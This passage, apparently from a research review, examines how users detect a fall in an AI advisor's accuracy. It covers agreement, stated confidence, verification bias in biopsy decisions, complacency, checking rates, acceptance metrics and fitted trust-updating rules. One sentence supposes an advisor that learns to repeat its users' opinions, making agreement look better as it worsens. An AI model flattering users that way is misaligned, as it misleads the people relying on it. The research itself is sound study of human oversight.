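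These experiments used an old model, and newer models may fail in other places, but the risk to a user's judgment doesn't depend on those details. Suppose an advisor with 90% accuracy makes its errors evenly across easy and hard cases. Each known error then provides 1.10 nats of evidence for a fall to 70%, whether the case was easy or hard. A user who treats one silly mistake as proof of incompetence will raise a false alarm while the advisor is still at 90%. If the advisor then declines mainly on hard cases, the same user will recognise few of the new errors and excuse those they learn about.

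### Agreement as a substitute for grades

A user who can't tell whether the advisor is right can still see whether it agrees with them. Agreement is evidence that the advisor is right if the user is better than chance, because two judges who are both usually right will usually agree. In the running example, a user who is right 75% of the time unaided agrees with the advisor on 70% of two-answer cases before the advisor's accuracy falls and on 60% afterward, if their errors are independent. The method in the previous section gives the weight of this evidence and the number of cases a perfect observer would need to detect the fall from agreement alone, without knowing when it might have happened.

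| User's own accuracy | Agreement at 90% | Agreement at 70% | Average evidence per case (nats) | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 68% | 0.105 | 66 |
| 75% | 70% | 60% | 0.023 | 306 |
| 60% | 58% | 54% | 0.003 | about 2,100 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | never |

An expert who is right 95% of the time can almost do without feedback, because comparing their own answers with the advisor's gives enough evidence after 66 cases, not many more than the 45 needed with graded answers. For a user who is right 75% of the time, each comparison gives about a seventh as much evidence as a graded answer, so collecting enough takes about six working weeks at ten cases a day. A user who is guessing learns nothing from agreement, however long they use the advisor. These figures also assume that users form an answer before they see the advice and remember how often the two matched, which few people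 are likely to do.

People judge advisors by agreement. Pescetelli and Yeung (2021), whose experiments Jones and colleagues summarise, found that participants without feedback could tell better advisors from worse ones, and that this ability depended on how confidently the advisor agreed with them. Participants trusted advisors who confidently shared their views, which worked to the extent that those views were correct. Jones and colleagues prevented their participants from using agreement this way by having the assistants agree with each of them exactly half the time, which may be one reason the participants learned so little.

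*Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) reports three randomized experiments. When participants had no information about a model's performance, their reliance on it depended on how often it agreed with them in cases where they felt highly confident. Their confidence when they disagreed with the model altered this effect, as did information about its overall performance. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) describes the paper as one of only a few on how people rely on AI when performance feedback is scarce.

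Giving most weight to confident cases is sensible because people are usually more accurate when they feel sure, which moves them up the table. But the rule fails if the confidence is misplaced. On the difficult questions that Jones and colleagues chose, 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. A user who is right in only 55% of confident cases would need more than 8,000 of them to detect the fall in the advisor's accuracy from 90% to 70% by agreement. Feeling like an expert doesn't help much either. Participants who claimed more expertise in physics, logic or probability were no harder to talk out of their answers, although those who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade.

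Shared errors are a more serious problem because they can make agreement rise as the advisor gets worse. In the first section's example, the user is wrong in 50 of 200 cases. Each case has two possible answers, so the user and advisor agree whenever both are wrong. At 90% accuracy, the advisor makes 20 errors, 5 of them on cases the user also gets wrong, and the two agree in 140 cases. If the advisor's accuracy falls to 70% and all 40 new errors are on cases the user also gets wrong, agreement rises to 180 cases. A user who judges the advisor by agreement would conclude that it has improved.

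That is the extreme case, but smaller overlaps could also occur. For example, a doctor and a model may both misclassify a skin lesion as harmless for the same reason. In the running example, agreement stops falling once half of the new errors are on cases that the user also gets wrong. An advisor that learned to repeat its users' opinions would produce the same effect.

Even a genuine drop in agreement between the user and the advisor may mean that the advisor has become worse, that the cases have become harder, or that the user is tired. The user needs a grade, not just a record of agreement, to learn which of them was wrong in a particular case.

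### Learning to read stated confidence

Many advisors give a confidence level with each recommendation, such as "85% confident". Rechkemmer and Yin, in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, found that a model's stated confidence significantly affects lay people's beliefs about the model. This number is useful only if it has a stable relation to accuracy, and it may be systematically too high or too low.

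Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn to correct for this. They showed 200 online participants a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's judgment of which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that judgment. Participants said whether the AI was correct and found out immediately. Each colour had the same number of dots, so participants could do well over the 50 trials only by learning what the confidence figures meant. The AI was right half the time in every condition.

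Li and Steyvers randomly assigned participants to one of four kinds of AI. The table gives the median confidence implied by the distributions they used, and how often participants judged the AI correctly in the first and last ten trials.

| Condition | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Correct judgments, trials 1–10 | Correct judgments, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
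| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

By the end, participants did as well with an overconfident or underconfident AI as with the standard one. Participants with the overconfident AI mistook 62% of its wrong answers for correct ones at first, but only 19% in the last trials. The reversed condition was harder because the AI was probably wrong when it expressed high confidence, but average performance still rose from below chance to 69%.

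To describe what changed, Li and Steyvers fitted a model with two quantities for each person:

log-odds of perceived accuracy = b + w × log-odds of stated confidence

Here b is baseline trust and w is sensitivity to the confidence figure. Initial averages were b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, so a typical participant read "50% confident" as about 65% likely to be right and "90% confident" as about 89%. After each trial, both quantities changed by a fraction of the difference between what the participant expected and what happened. In the reversed condition, w has to become negative, and it reached an average of −2.15 among people who learned the task. But 44% of participants in that condition did not perform above 60% over the last 20 trials. Their average w ended at 0.01, which means they had stopped believing the confidence figures but had not discovered that they could interpret them in reverse.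 In the other conditions, fewer than 15% failed to learn.

This is the most encouraging result on what users can learn, but it depends on conditions that favour learning. Participants got feedback on every trial and had no task other than judging the AI. The AI's confidence figures separated right from wrong answers so well that an ideal observer would have been correct 97% of the time, and each figure meant the same thing throughout.

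An advisor whose accuracy declines may no longer meet that last condition. If its average stated confidence falls from 90% to 70% along with its accuracy, an attentive user can see the decline without any feedback. If it keeps stating 90%, a user who had correctly learned to take that figure at face value will now trust the advisor too much, and will have to relearn from outcomes what the figure means.

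## How accepting and checking advice decides which errors are seen

Outside experiments, people learn how only some of their decisions turned out, and what they decide partly determines which ones. A doctor who orders a biopsy gets a result, but one who sends the patient home may never learn whether that was right. Two people with the same advisor can therefore see very different samples of its errors.

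### Learning only from biopsies

In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (2023), de Véricourt and Gurkan analyse this problem mathematically. A machine recommends for or against a biopsy for one patient after another, and a doctor with her own opinion makes the decision. The machine's quality never changes, but she doesn't know whether it is better or worse than she is. She orders a biopsy if the patient seems likely enough to be ill, given both opinions and how good she currently thinks the machine is. The biopsy reveals whether the machine was right. Without one, she doesn't change her belief about the machine, a habit de Véricourt and Gurkan call verification bias.

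De Véricourt and Gurkan express her belief as log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that she has the better machine. After each biopsy it moves by a log-likelihood ratio, like the running sum of evidence in the second section:

new log-odds = old log-odds + ln (probability of this recommendation from the better machine ÷ probability of it from the worse machine)

Both probabilities are conditional on the biopsy result. Each step depends on chance, so the belief follows a random walk, and the direction of its average step determines where it ends up.

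Suppose the better machine is right 90% of the time and the worse one 70%, for both ill and healthy patients. Each recommendation that a biopsy confirms adds 0.25 to the log-odds that the doctor has the better machine, and each one that a biopsy contradicts subtracts 1.10. A doctor who ignores the machine and orders biopsies on her own judgement will eventually learn which machine she has, because her biopsies include patients the machine would have sent home. A doctor who always follows the machine sees its false alarms but none of the illnesses it misses. The table shows what she sees in 100 patients and how her belief changes.

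| Patients who are ill | Machine's accuracy | Correct biopsies (seen) | Unnecessary biopsies (seen) | Missed illnesses (unseen) | Correct all-clears (unseen) | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 18 | 8 | 2 | 72 | −4.3 |
| 20% | 70% | 14 | 24 | 6 | 56 | −22.8 |
| 80% | 90% | 72 | 2 | 8 | 18 | +15.9 |
| 80% | 70% | 56 | 6 | 24 | 14 | +7.5 |

When 20% of patients are ill, this doctor becomes convinced that even the 90% machine is the worse kind, because she counts its eight unnecessary biopsies but not its 72 correct all-clears. When 80% are ill, she becomes convinced that the 70% machine is the better kind, because 24 of its 30 errors are illnesses that nobody discovers. With these accuracies, she can tell the two machines apart only if between 33% and 65% of patients are ill.

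In the full model, the doctor follows the machine when she has learned to think highly of it and her own judgement when she hasn't. This prevents some of the mistakes, but de Véricourt and Gurkan prove that two failures remain. If the machine is better but illness is rare (below 33% here), she never settles on whether to trust it. While she follows the machine, its false alarms lower her opinion of it. Once she returns to her own judgement, she learns from her biopsies that the machine is good and starts following it again. If the machine is worse and illness is common (above 65%), early luck decides the outcome. If the machine happens to do well at the start, this can lead her to follow it, which hides most of its errors, and she may then trust it permanently.

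The model assumes that the machine's quality is fixed, but the same arithmetic applies to a decline. Where 80% of patients are ill, a fall in quality from 90% to 70% slows the growth of the follower's confidence from 15.9 to 7.5 per 100 patients. Her confidence still grows, so she will never detect the fall. Where 20% are ill, the same fall triples the number of unnecessary biopsies, and her confidence in the machine drops quickly.

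Both failures disappear if the doctor also learns from patients who had no biopsy, by noting whether the machine agreed with her and weighting that correctly. Agreement is weak evidence, as the previous section showed, but it covers the cases that biopsies leave out. General mistrust is a poorer remedy. A doctor who gave every error slightly more than 2.1 times its proper weight would always detect the 70% machine, even where 80% of patients are ill, but she might also permanently reject a 90% machine.

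These proofs assume an idealised doctor who knows how common the illness is, how good her own judgement is and the two levels of quality the machine could have. They don't show how often real doctors make these mistakes, but they offer an explanation for behaviour that looks like prejudice. In *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* (2023), a summary of the research, de Véricourt suggests that mistrust may not be the only reason people override good machines.

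### When rejecting advice hides an improvement

A doctor learns whether advice about a biopsy was right by doing the biopsy, so she learns nothing when she accepts a recommendation against one. In many other tasks, people see the outcome by following the advice. An investor who buys a recommended share finds out how it performs, and a driver who takes a suggested route finds out how long it takes. In these tasks, people who often accept advice learn the most about the advisor, while those who often reject it may miss an improvement in its accuracy.

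At the threshold used in the second section, a perfect observer needs about 59 graded answers to detect that an advisor's accuracy has improved from 70% to 90%. If users see results only for the advice they accept, a user who accepts nine recommendations in ten needs about 66 recommendations to collect that many, or seven working days at ten a day. A user who accepts one in ten needs 590, which takes almost twelve weeks, and a user who rejects everything never detects the improvement. However, rejecting advice is as informative as accepting it when there are only two options and the result of either one shows which was right.

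People who often reject an advisor's advice are also slow to notice a decline, but missing it does them little harm. Missing an improvement harms them more. Someone who gave up on an advisor after a bad month may still be avoiding it long after the supplier has fixed the problem.

### When errors show only if the user checks

Users learn much less from accepting advice when a wrong answer looks like a right one and causes no immediate trouble. In *Bias in the Loop*, for example, 2,784 participants saw tables from corporate emissions reports and had to accept or flag the values an AI had extracted from them. In a task like this, a reviewer who accepts a value without reading the table has no reason to suspect it is wrong.

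Suppose a user receives 100 recommendations, is ready to accept 90 of them, and checks some of those 90. The checks are random and uncover every error, and the 90 are as accurate as the other 10. The last column gives the number of recommendations the user must receive to make 45 checks, which is enough for a perfect observer to detect the fall in accuracy.

| Share checked | Checks | Errors seen at 90% | Errors seen at 70% | Errors missed at 70% | Recommendations for 45 checks |
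|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 24.3 | 500 |
| 50% | 45 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 100 |
| 100% | 90 | 9 | 27 | 0 | 50 |

For a user who checks a tenth, the fall in accuracy adds about 18 errors per 100 recommendations, but the user sees fewer than two of them. Chance can easily hide a difference that small. About one such user in five will see no more than one error in the nine checks after the fall, which is typical of an advisor that is 90% accurate. At ten recommendations a day, this user needs ten weeks to collect 45 checks, while a user who checks half needs two.

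In practice, users also miss some errors when they check. If a user checks half of the accepted recommendations but recognises only half of the errors in the ones checked, the errors seen rise from 2.25 to 6.75 when the advisor declines. Because the user counts the missed errors as correct answers, the advisor's accuracy seems to fall only from 95% to 85%, and this smaller drop takes longer to detect.

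Users may also check the answers that look doubtful instead of choosing at random. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports an experiment on how people verify a language model's answers. With one way of displaying the model's uncertainty, participants clicked links for 11.8% of correct answers and 20.4% of wrong ones. The baseline condition showed no significant difference, so without such help people may check wrong answers about as often as correct ones. If the user in the table checked at the 11.8% and 20.4% rates, the errors seen would rise from 1.8 in 11 checks to 5.5 in 13. This increase is easier to notice, but a user who took these checks as typical would estimate the advisor's accuracy at 84% before the fall and 57% after it.

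### Complacency

Aviation researchers worried about too little checking long before present-day AI. They use "complacency" to mean a lack of vigilance that comes from assuming, without good reason, that a system is working properly. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues describe an experiment with 24 adults in a simple flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system watched four gauges. Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block, and participants had to catch those the system missed.

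For one group, the system's reliability was constant. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block for half the group and 9 of 16 for the other half. For the second group, its reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. When the system missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and if the participant missed it too, the fault corrected itself after ten seconds. A participant who wasn't looking at the gauges therefore got no sign that the system had failed.

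The two groups caught similar numbers of the faults that the automation missed in the first block, but the group with changing reliability did significantly better in all eleven that followed. Its detection rate exceeded 80% after the fourth block, while the constant-reliability group's stayed low. When the automation stopped catching any faults after 100 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but did not catch up. In a 1993 article, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported the same contrast after about 20 minutes of automation. They also found that it disappeared when watching the gauges was the only task, which suggests that participants could notice the failures but had turned their attention elsewhere.

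The experiment was small, and a system that changes every ten minutes gives people far more reason to watch it than an advisor whose accuracy falls once. The result is still a reason to be wary of advisors with a long, steady record, because the participants least prepared for the breakdown were those whose system had never changed. Whether a system's accuracy changed also mattered more than how accurate it was. Within the constant group, Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between participants whose system caught 88% of faults and those whose system caught 56%, although they could easily have missed one with so few participants.

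More recent theory gives more weight to quality. Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, proposes that people are less likely to check an assistant's verdict the more reliable they believe it to be and the more effort checking takes, and more likely to check if they trust their own judgement. If a task can't be completed without checking, they have no choice. Trattner has so far tested the theory only in simulations, but earlier research supports the link between reliability and checking. He cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey for the finding that people monitor an aid less once it has proved reliable, and a 2008 experiment by Bahner and colleagues in which people who had experienced an aid's failures checked it more than people who had only heard about them. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found in an online fact-checking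 experiment that people also put in less effort when the AI's predictions were confident.

In Trattner's setting, learners see a correct explanation after every claim, so those who check less still find out about the errors. Most users of an advisor get no such explanation. For them, a good record can reduce checking, and with less checking they find fewer errors, so the record continues to look good. If detecting a fall in accuracy took 50 checks, a user who checked half of the accepted advice in the first month and a tenth by the sixth would need 100 accepted recommendations to detect a fall in the first month, but 500 in the sixth. The reverse can also happen. One embarrassing error may lead the user to check more, find other errors and then check even more. A decline could therefore go unnoticed for months and then become obvious within days.

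### How often people check

Surveys differ widely on how often people check AI output. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites an EY survey in which fewer than one in three users verified AI-generated content, and a study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking it. Computer science students reported much more checking in *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields* (2026). For any given assignment, no more than 8% of those who had used a language model said they had not verified its output.

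Circumstances explain part of the difference. *Less Deliberate in Teams* (2026) found that an average of 12.2% of students reported no verification on individual assignments, compared with 32.6% on team projects. On the first team project, 61.4% reported none, and only 6% ran tests. Shared responsibility is one plausible explanation, but the report gives no definite reason to assume that each student expected a teammate to check.

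The wording of survey questions probably matters as much. A student who tests one function and copies ten others can truthfully say they verified the output for that assignment. How soon a user sees a decline depends on the share of individual recommendations they check, and few surveys ask about that. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people agreed only slightly that they often double-checked a chatbot's answers (an average of 3.4, where about 3 meant neither agreeing nor disagreeing). They agreed just as weakly that they checked only when something seemed obviously false. Link clicks in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* are a more direct measure. Participants clicked links for between about one in eight and one in five answers, but some also searched the web, so clicks alone understate how much they checked.

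The students' most common method was manual reasoning, which 71% to 82% of them used, depending on the assignment. This method also depends on what the user knows. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over six months, with 21 to 36 participants each time. On harder problems, participants were less confident that they could prove an answer correct, and their answers were more often wrong. The samples were too small and too uniform to support broad conclusions about other users.

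### Why a steady acceptance rate proves little

The acceptance rate is tempting as a measure of quality because software can record it automatically, without anyone knowing the correct answers. If users accepted correct advice and rejected wrong advice, it would equal the advisor's accuracy. In practice it also depends on how users treat errors:

acceptance rate = accuracy × share of correct advice accepted + (1 − accuracy) × share of wrong advice accepted

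Choudhury and colleagues found that clinicians accepted 84% of correct recommendations and 50% of wrong ones. At those rates, a fall in the advisor's accuracy from 90% to 70% would lower the overall acceptance rate only from 81% to 74%. If growing familiarity meanwhile led clinicians to accept 90% of correct recommendations and 60% of wrong ones, the overall rate would stay at 81%, while the number of wrong recommendations accepted would rise from 5 to 18 per 100 recommendations. Users who can't tell good advice from bad accept the same share of recommendations whatever the advisor's accuracy.

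The acceptance rate can even rise while the advisor's accuracy falls. Suppose the user in the checking example rejects every error found by checking. When the advisor is 90% accurate and the user checks half of the 90 recommendations, the checks find 4.5 errors and the user accepts the other 85.5 recommendations. If accuracy then falls to 70% and the user, after months of good results, checks only a tenth, the checks find 2.7 errors and the user accepts 87.3 recommendations. Anyone watching the acceptance rate would see a slight improvement, although the number of accepted errors had risen from 4.5 to 24.3.

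This mistake is especially easy to make with coding assistants. A programmer accepts a suggested function in a second, but a bug in it may appear weeks later in somebody else's work. The acceptance rate also doesn't show whether a programmer tests every suggestion or none. The share of checked recommendations that turn out to be wrong is a better guide. In the example, it rises from 10% to 30%, as does the advisor's error rate, but the two match only because the user chooses at random which recommendations to check.

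## How users update their estimate of the advisor

When users learn whether a recommendation was right, they have to decide how much that result should change their estimate of the advisor's accuracy. Giving each result little weight makes the estimate slow to reflect a fall from 90% to 70%, but if users give each result a lot of weight, their estimate jumps around even when the advisor hasn't changed. Psychologists describe the possible compromises as learning rules, which are formulas that turn a sequence of right and wrong answers into an estimate of accuracy.

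### Four learning rules

The simplest rule is a running average of all experience. Most people have some opinion of an advisor before they use it, and the rule can treat this opinion as a number of imaginary earlier answers, p correct and q wrong:

estimate = (p + correct answers) ÷ (p + q + all answers)

A user who starts with p = 9 and q = 1 behaves as if they had already seen nine correct answers and one wrong one. The running average gives the first answer as much weight as the latest, which is appropriate only if the advisor's accuracy doesn't change.

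The delta rule gives recent answers more weight. After each answer, the estimate moves a fixed fraction of the way toward the result:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (result − old estimate)

The result is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The difference in brackets is the surprise, and α is the learning rate. If the estimate is 90% and the learning rate is 0.1, a wrong answer lowers the estimate by 9 percentage points, while a correct one raises it by 1. Older answers count for less. The latest answer has a weight of 10% in the estimate, the one ten answers earlier 3.5%, and the one 50 answers earlier 0.05%.

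In the two-kernel delta rule, the user keeps two estimates of the advisor's accuracy, a slow one with a low learning rate and a fast one with a high learning rate. The user normally relies on the slow estimate. If the gap between the two exceeds a threshold, suggesting that the advisor may have changed, the user relies on the fast estimate until the gap closes. The learning rate therefore depends on volatility, meaning how unsettled the advisor's recent record looks.

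The fourth rule allows successes and failures to carry different weights. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, represent trust as a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible the user finds each value between 0 and 1. Its average is

trust = (p + wₛ × successes) ÷ (p + q + wₛ × successes + w_f × failures)

With equal weights, this is a running average. With unequal weights, trust never settles at the advisor's true accuracy r, however long the user works with it. It settles at

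r × wₛ ÷ [r × wₛ + (1 − r) × w_f]

Guo and Yang illustrate the model with a weight of 20 for successes and 50 for failures. With those weights, a user would eventually estimate an advisor's accuracy at 78% if it were actually 90%, and at 48% if it were actually 70%.

### The price of a fast rule

Suppose an advisor gives 100 answers at 90% accuracy, and then its accuracy falls to 70%. The table shows the average estimate under each rule, leaving out any starting opinion. The last two columns show how much a single error just before the fall would lower the estimate, and how much the estimate varies by chance (its standard deviation) while accuracy is still 90%.

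| Rule | Before the fall | 20 answers later | 100 answers later | Effect of one error | Chance variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running average | 90% | 87% | 80% | 0.9 points | 3.0 points |
| Delta rule, rate 0.03 | 90% | 81% | 71% | 2.7 points | 3.7 points |
| Delta rule, rate 0.1 | 90% | 72% | 70% | 9 points | 6.9 points |
| Delta rule, rate 0.35 | 90% | 70% | 70% | 31.5 points | 13.8 points |
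| Beta model, failures weighted 2.5 times | 78% | 72% | 62% | 1.7 points | 5.7 points |

After 20 answers at the lower accuracy, the running average has barely moved, while the delta rule with a rate of 0.1 has almost reached the new level. But the delta rule's estimate also fluctuates much more when the advisor's accuracy hasn't changed. At a rate of 0.1, it is as noisy as an average of the last 19 answers, even if the user has seen hundreds. If the estimate is 90% and the advisor makes an error, a second error within the next six answers will push the estimate below 80%. When the advisor's accuracy is 90%, 47% of errors are followed by another within six answers.

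With this learning rate, normal fluctuations can bring a user's estimate to 80% whether the advisor is still 90% accurate or has fallen to 70%, so the user can't conclude much from that estimate. The perfect observer avoids this problem by adding up the evidence for a change separately from the estimate, but still needs about 45 graded answers to detect the drop.

A user's rating needs to be compared with the same user's earlier ratings, because users can reach the same rating after different declines. Twenty answers after the advisor's accuracy falls, the delta rule with a rate of 0.1 and the beta model with heavily weighted failures both give an estimate of 72%. But the user who follows the delta rule has come down 18 points from 90%, while the user who follows the beta model has come down only 6 points from 78%, which was too low before the fall.

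### Which rule people follow

*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) tested these ideas on data from three earlier experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues. Students classified ships on a simulated sea chart with the help of an automated advisor. For each ship, they gave their own answer, saw the advice, accepted or rejected it, and learned the correct answer. They then moved a slider to show how likely they thought the advisor was to be right about the next ship. The advisor's accuracy changed without warning in seven of the eight conditions. Strickland and colleagues left out 20 of the 260 students because they did not seem to take the ratings seriously.

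The researchers fitted eight models to each person's ratings and compared them using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises poor fit and extra parameters, so a lower score is better. The table shows how far three of the models fell behind the two-kernel rule in each condition, with scores summed across participants. The "running average" is the version with a starting opinion, and "no updating" assumes the person's estimate never changes.

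| Advisor's accuracy (number of ships) | Single delta rule | Running average | No updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (40), then 75% (80) | 342 | 1,016 | 1,214 |
| 60% (40), then 75% (80) | 226 | 873 | 1,124 |
| 95% and 55% alternating every 40, high first | 449 | 2,089 | 2,276 |
| 55% and 95% alternating every 40, low first | 213 | 1,441 | 1,508 |
| 75% throughout (160) | 387 | 1,122 | 981 |
| 90% (40), 30% (40), 90% (80) | 335 | 2,645 | 2,978 |
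| 90% (40), 50% (40), 90% (80) | 375 | 1,764 | 2,100 |
| 90% (40), 70% (40), 90% (80) | 87 | 376 | 274 |

The two-kernel rule performed better than all seven competing models in every condition except the one in which the advisor's accuracy alternated, starting at 55%. In that condition, a model in which people judge the advisor by a single past result they recall performed better, but only because of one participant with unusual ratings.

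For participants whose advisor stayed at 75% accuracy, a running average would have been the ideal rule, but it described their ratings worse than assuming that they learned nothing. They reacted strongly to the latest result even though accuracy wasn't changing, which is the drawback of a rule that updates quickly.

It is less clear that people detect volatility and adjust their learning rate to it. Strickland and colleagues explain that a single delta rule could not match both the large effect of the latest answer and the slow drift of ratings over many answers, but two rates could. In their model, a user reports the slow estimate unless the fast one differs from it by more than a threshold. In the condition where the advisor's accuracy fell from 90% to 75%, participants' average fitted values were 0.03 for the slow rate, 0.35 for the fast rate and 31 points for the threshold. Suppose a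 user with these values has both estimates at 90%. After one error, the slow estimate is 87% and the fast one 59%, so the gap is just under the threshold and the user reports 87%. After a second error in a row, the gap is 47 points and the user reports 38%. One correct answer then narrows the gap enough for the user to return to the slow estimate, now 85%.

An advisor with 90% accuracy makes two errors in a row about once every 110 answers, and one with 70% accuracy does so about once every 14. The sudden drops in trust that follow two errors in a row therefore become more common after a decline, but each may last only one answer. The slow estimate takes 20 answers to fall from 90% to 81%. The two-kernel rule may fit better because people combine a slowly changing opinion of the advisor with a brief reaction to its latest errors, and not because they learn faster once they suspect a change.

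### One average, many learners

A rule that fits a group best may describe only some of its members. For 83% of participants, one model fitted clearly better than the others. Among these participants, the two delta rules together fitted best for 26% to 61%, depending on the condition, and the running average for at most 9%. Up to 37% followed a stepwise rule, which Strickland and colleagues call "if it ain't broke". A person using this rule keeps their estimate until the evidence against it is strong enough, then starts a new one from the answers since the apparent change.

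The fall from 90% to 70% produced the weakest signs of learning. In that condition, a model with no updating best described 47% of participants with a clear result, but the percentages imply that this was only about nine of 19 people. The BIC also favours simple models when there is little change to explain. Even participants who were learning could have looked as if they weren't, because the average slow rate in this condition was only 0.01. At that rate, an estimate of 90% drops only to 83% over the 40 answers at 70% accuracy before the advisor recovered.

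How researchers collect ratings may also affect which rule the ratings appear to support. In the experiments by Gallistel and colleagues that first supported the stepwise rule, the slider started at the participant's previous answer, so keeping the same estimate took no effort. Forsgren and colleagues argue that this discouraged small adjustments and made gradual learning look stepwise. In the ship experiments, the slider returned to 50% each time, so participants had to set their estimate again. This avoids that problem but may have pulled some ratings toward 50%.

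### From the estimate to the advice taken

A better estimate of the advisor is useful only if it affects decisions. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that participants who were more confident that an AI would be correct were substantially more likely to delegate decisions to it. The link was strongest in a grammar task and weakest in questions about images, where participants already delegated most decisions.

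Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, tested the effect of a temporary decline in the accuracy of advice. They asked 89 people to estimate the share of each colour in displays of blue and orange dots. Participants gave a first estimate on a sliding scale, usually saw a recommendation, gave a second estimate, and then saw the true share. At first, the recommendations were within 1.5 percentage points of the truth. For 20 trials in the middle of the experiment, they could be off by up to 10 points, and afterwards they were as accurate as before.

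| Phase | Average error of first estimate | Average error of advice | Average error of second estimate | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate advice | 3.06 points | 0.75 points | 1.58 points | 0.57 |
| Degraded advice | 2.91 points | 5.00 points | 2.75 points | 0.32 |
| Accurate advice again | 2.75 points | 0.75 points | 1.79 points | 0.46 |

Participants quickly gave the degraded advice less weight, but they did not fully restore that weight when the advice improved. In the last phase, the advice was as good as at the start and participants' own first estimates were better, yet their second estimates were worse because they used the advice too little.

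The "simple averaging strategy" in the title describes how a person combines their own first estimate with the recommendation in a single trial, not a running average of experience. The person moves the same fraction of the way toward the advice whether it is close to their estimate or far from it. Love and colleagues compared this with two alternatives, in which people give distant advice more weight because it makes them doubt themselves, or less weight because it makes them doubt the advisor. A constant fraction fitted best for 63 of the 89 participants in the first phase and 50 in the last. Only four people fitted the self-doubt pattern in both phases, and nobody consistently fitted the advisor-doubt pattern.

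The averaging strategy explains how people use a given level of trust, but a learning rule is needed to explain how they reach that level. The fraction changed between phases, and the experiment can't show which rule produced the change. Trust would recover slowly under a running average, because the bad phase stays in the record, and also under a rule that gives failures more weight. It would also recover slowly if people reasonably thought that an advisor that had gone wrong once might do so again.

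Love and colleagues suggest another reason trust is easier to lose than to regain. A single recommendation far from the truth contradicts the belief that the advisor is always close, but an accurate one is consistent with the belief that the advisor is erratic, because erratic advisors are sometimes right. This asymmetry is real but probably too weak to explain the result. Only 15% of the degraded recommendations would have fallen within 1.5 points of the truth by chance, so two or three accurate ones in a row were strong evidence that the advisor had recovered, and participants in the last phase saw many more than that. However, they did not know that the advisor had only two levels of accuracy.

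The first degraded recommendation was a small test of how people respond to worse advice before they get feedback on it. Participants gave it an average weight of 0.50, compared with 0.59 for the recommendation just before it, a drop that was slight at most and statistically uncertain. Most of the fall to 0.32 came after they saw how wrong the advice was.

### Why errors count for more than successes

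Several studies have found that an advisor's errors lower trust by more than its successes raise it. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* (Kim, Marshall and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 30 licensed US pharmacists checked whether the pills in 100 photographed bottles matched a reference image. An AI recommended accepting or rejecting each bottle and was right 82 times. After each decision, the pharmacists learned whether the bottle had been filled correctly and then rated their trust in the AI. Their trust changed significantly more after errors than after correct recommendations, which Kim and colleagues call a negativity bias.

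This result doesn't prove that the pharmacists gave errors extra weight. If a user correctly believes that an advisor is right 82% of the time, an error is a surprise of 82 points and a correct answer is a surprise of 18. Under a delta rule with one learning rate, an error therefore moves the user's estimate 4.6 times as far as a correct answer does. Correct answers are 4.6 times as common, so the estimate stays at 82% on average. Extra weight on errors would produce a drop larger than the surprise alone explains.

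Trust fell more when the AI approved a wrongly filled bottle, an error that could have harmed a patient, than when it rejected a correctly filled one. The AI made the first error twice and the second 16 times. The difference in trust was significant only among the 15 pharmacists who also saw a chart of the AI's uncertainty, possibly because the chart showed that the AI had been confident when it was wrong. These pharmacists' trust also fell when the AI correctly rejected a bottle. The charts for these cases often showed a lot of uncertainty, and some pharmacists said this made them doubt the AI. A rule that updates trust using only whether the AI was right or wrong can't reproduce a drop in trust after a correct answer.

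Guo and Yang's model is a better test of whether failures affect trust more than successes do, because it gives them separate weights. Even with equal weights, when trust is above 50%, a failure lowers trust more than a success raises it, because the failure is more surprising. Any difference between the fitted weights is therefore in addition to the effect of surprise. Guo and Yang applied the model to 39 people who flew four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' pictures. The participants had help from an automatic detector that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and they rated their trust in it after each of 100 trials. The fitted weight was generally higher for failures than for successes.

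But the weights also depend on how people use the rating scale. Suppose someone correctly believes that a detector is right 80% of the time but rates their trust in it at only 60 out of 100. To reproduce a steady rating of 60, the model must weight failures 2.7 times as heavily as successes, even if this person treats both alike. Some of the apparent extra weight on failures may therefore reflect demanding standards.

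The model predicted ratings well, with a typical error of 7 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 10 and 14 for two older models. It used each person's first ten ratings and every tenth one after that. Guo and Yang point out that it assumes the advisor's ability is constant. This matters here because the model never discounts old results, so each new result has less effect than the one before. A user who followed the model would respond to a late decline almost as slowly as one who kept a plain running average.

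### Ratings that stay where they are

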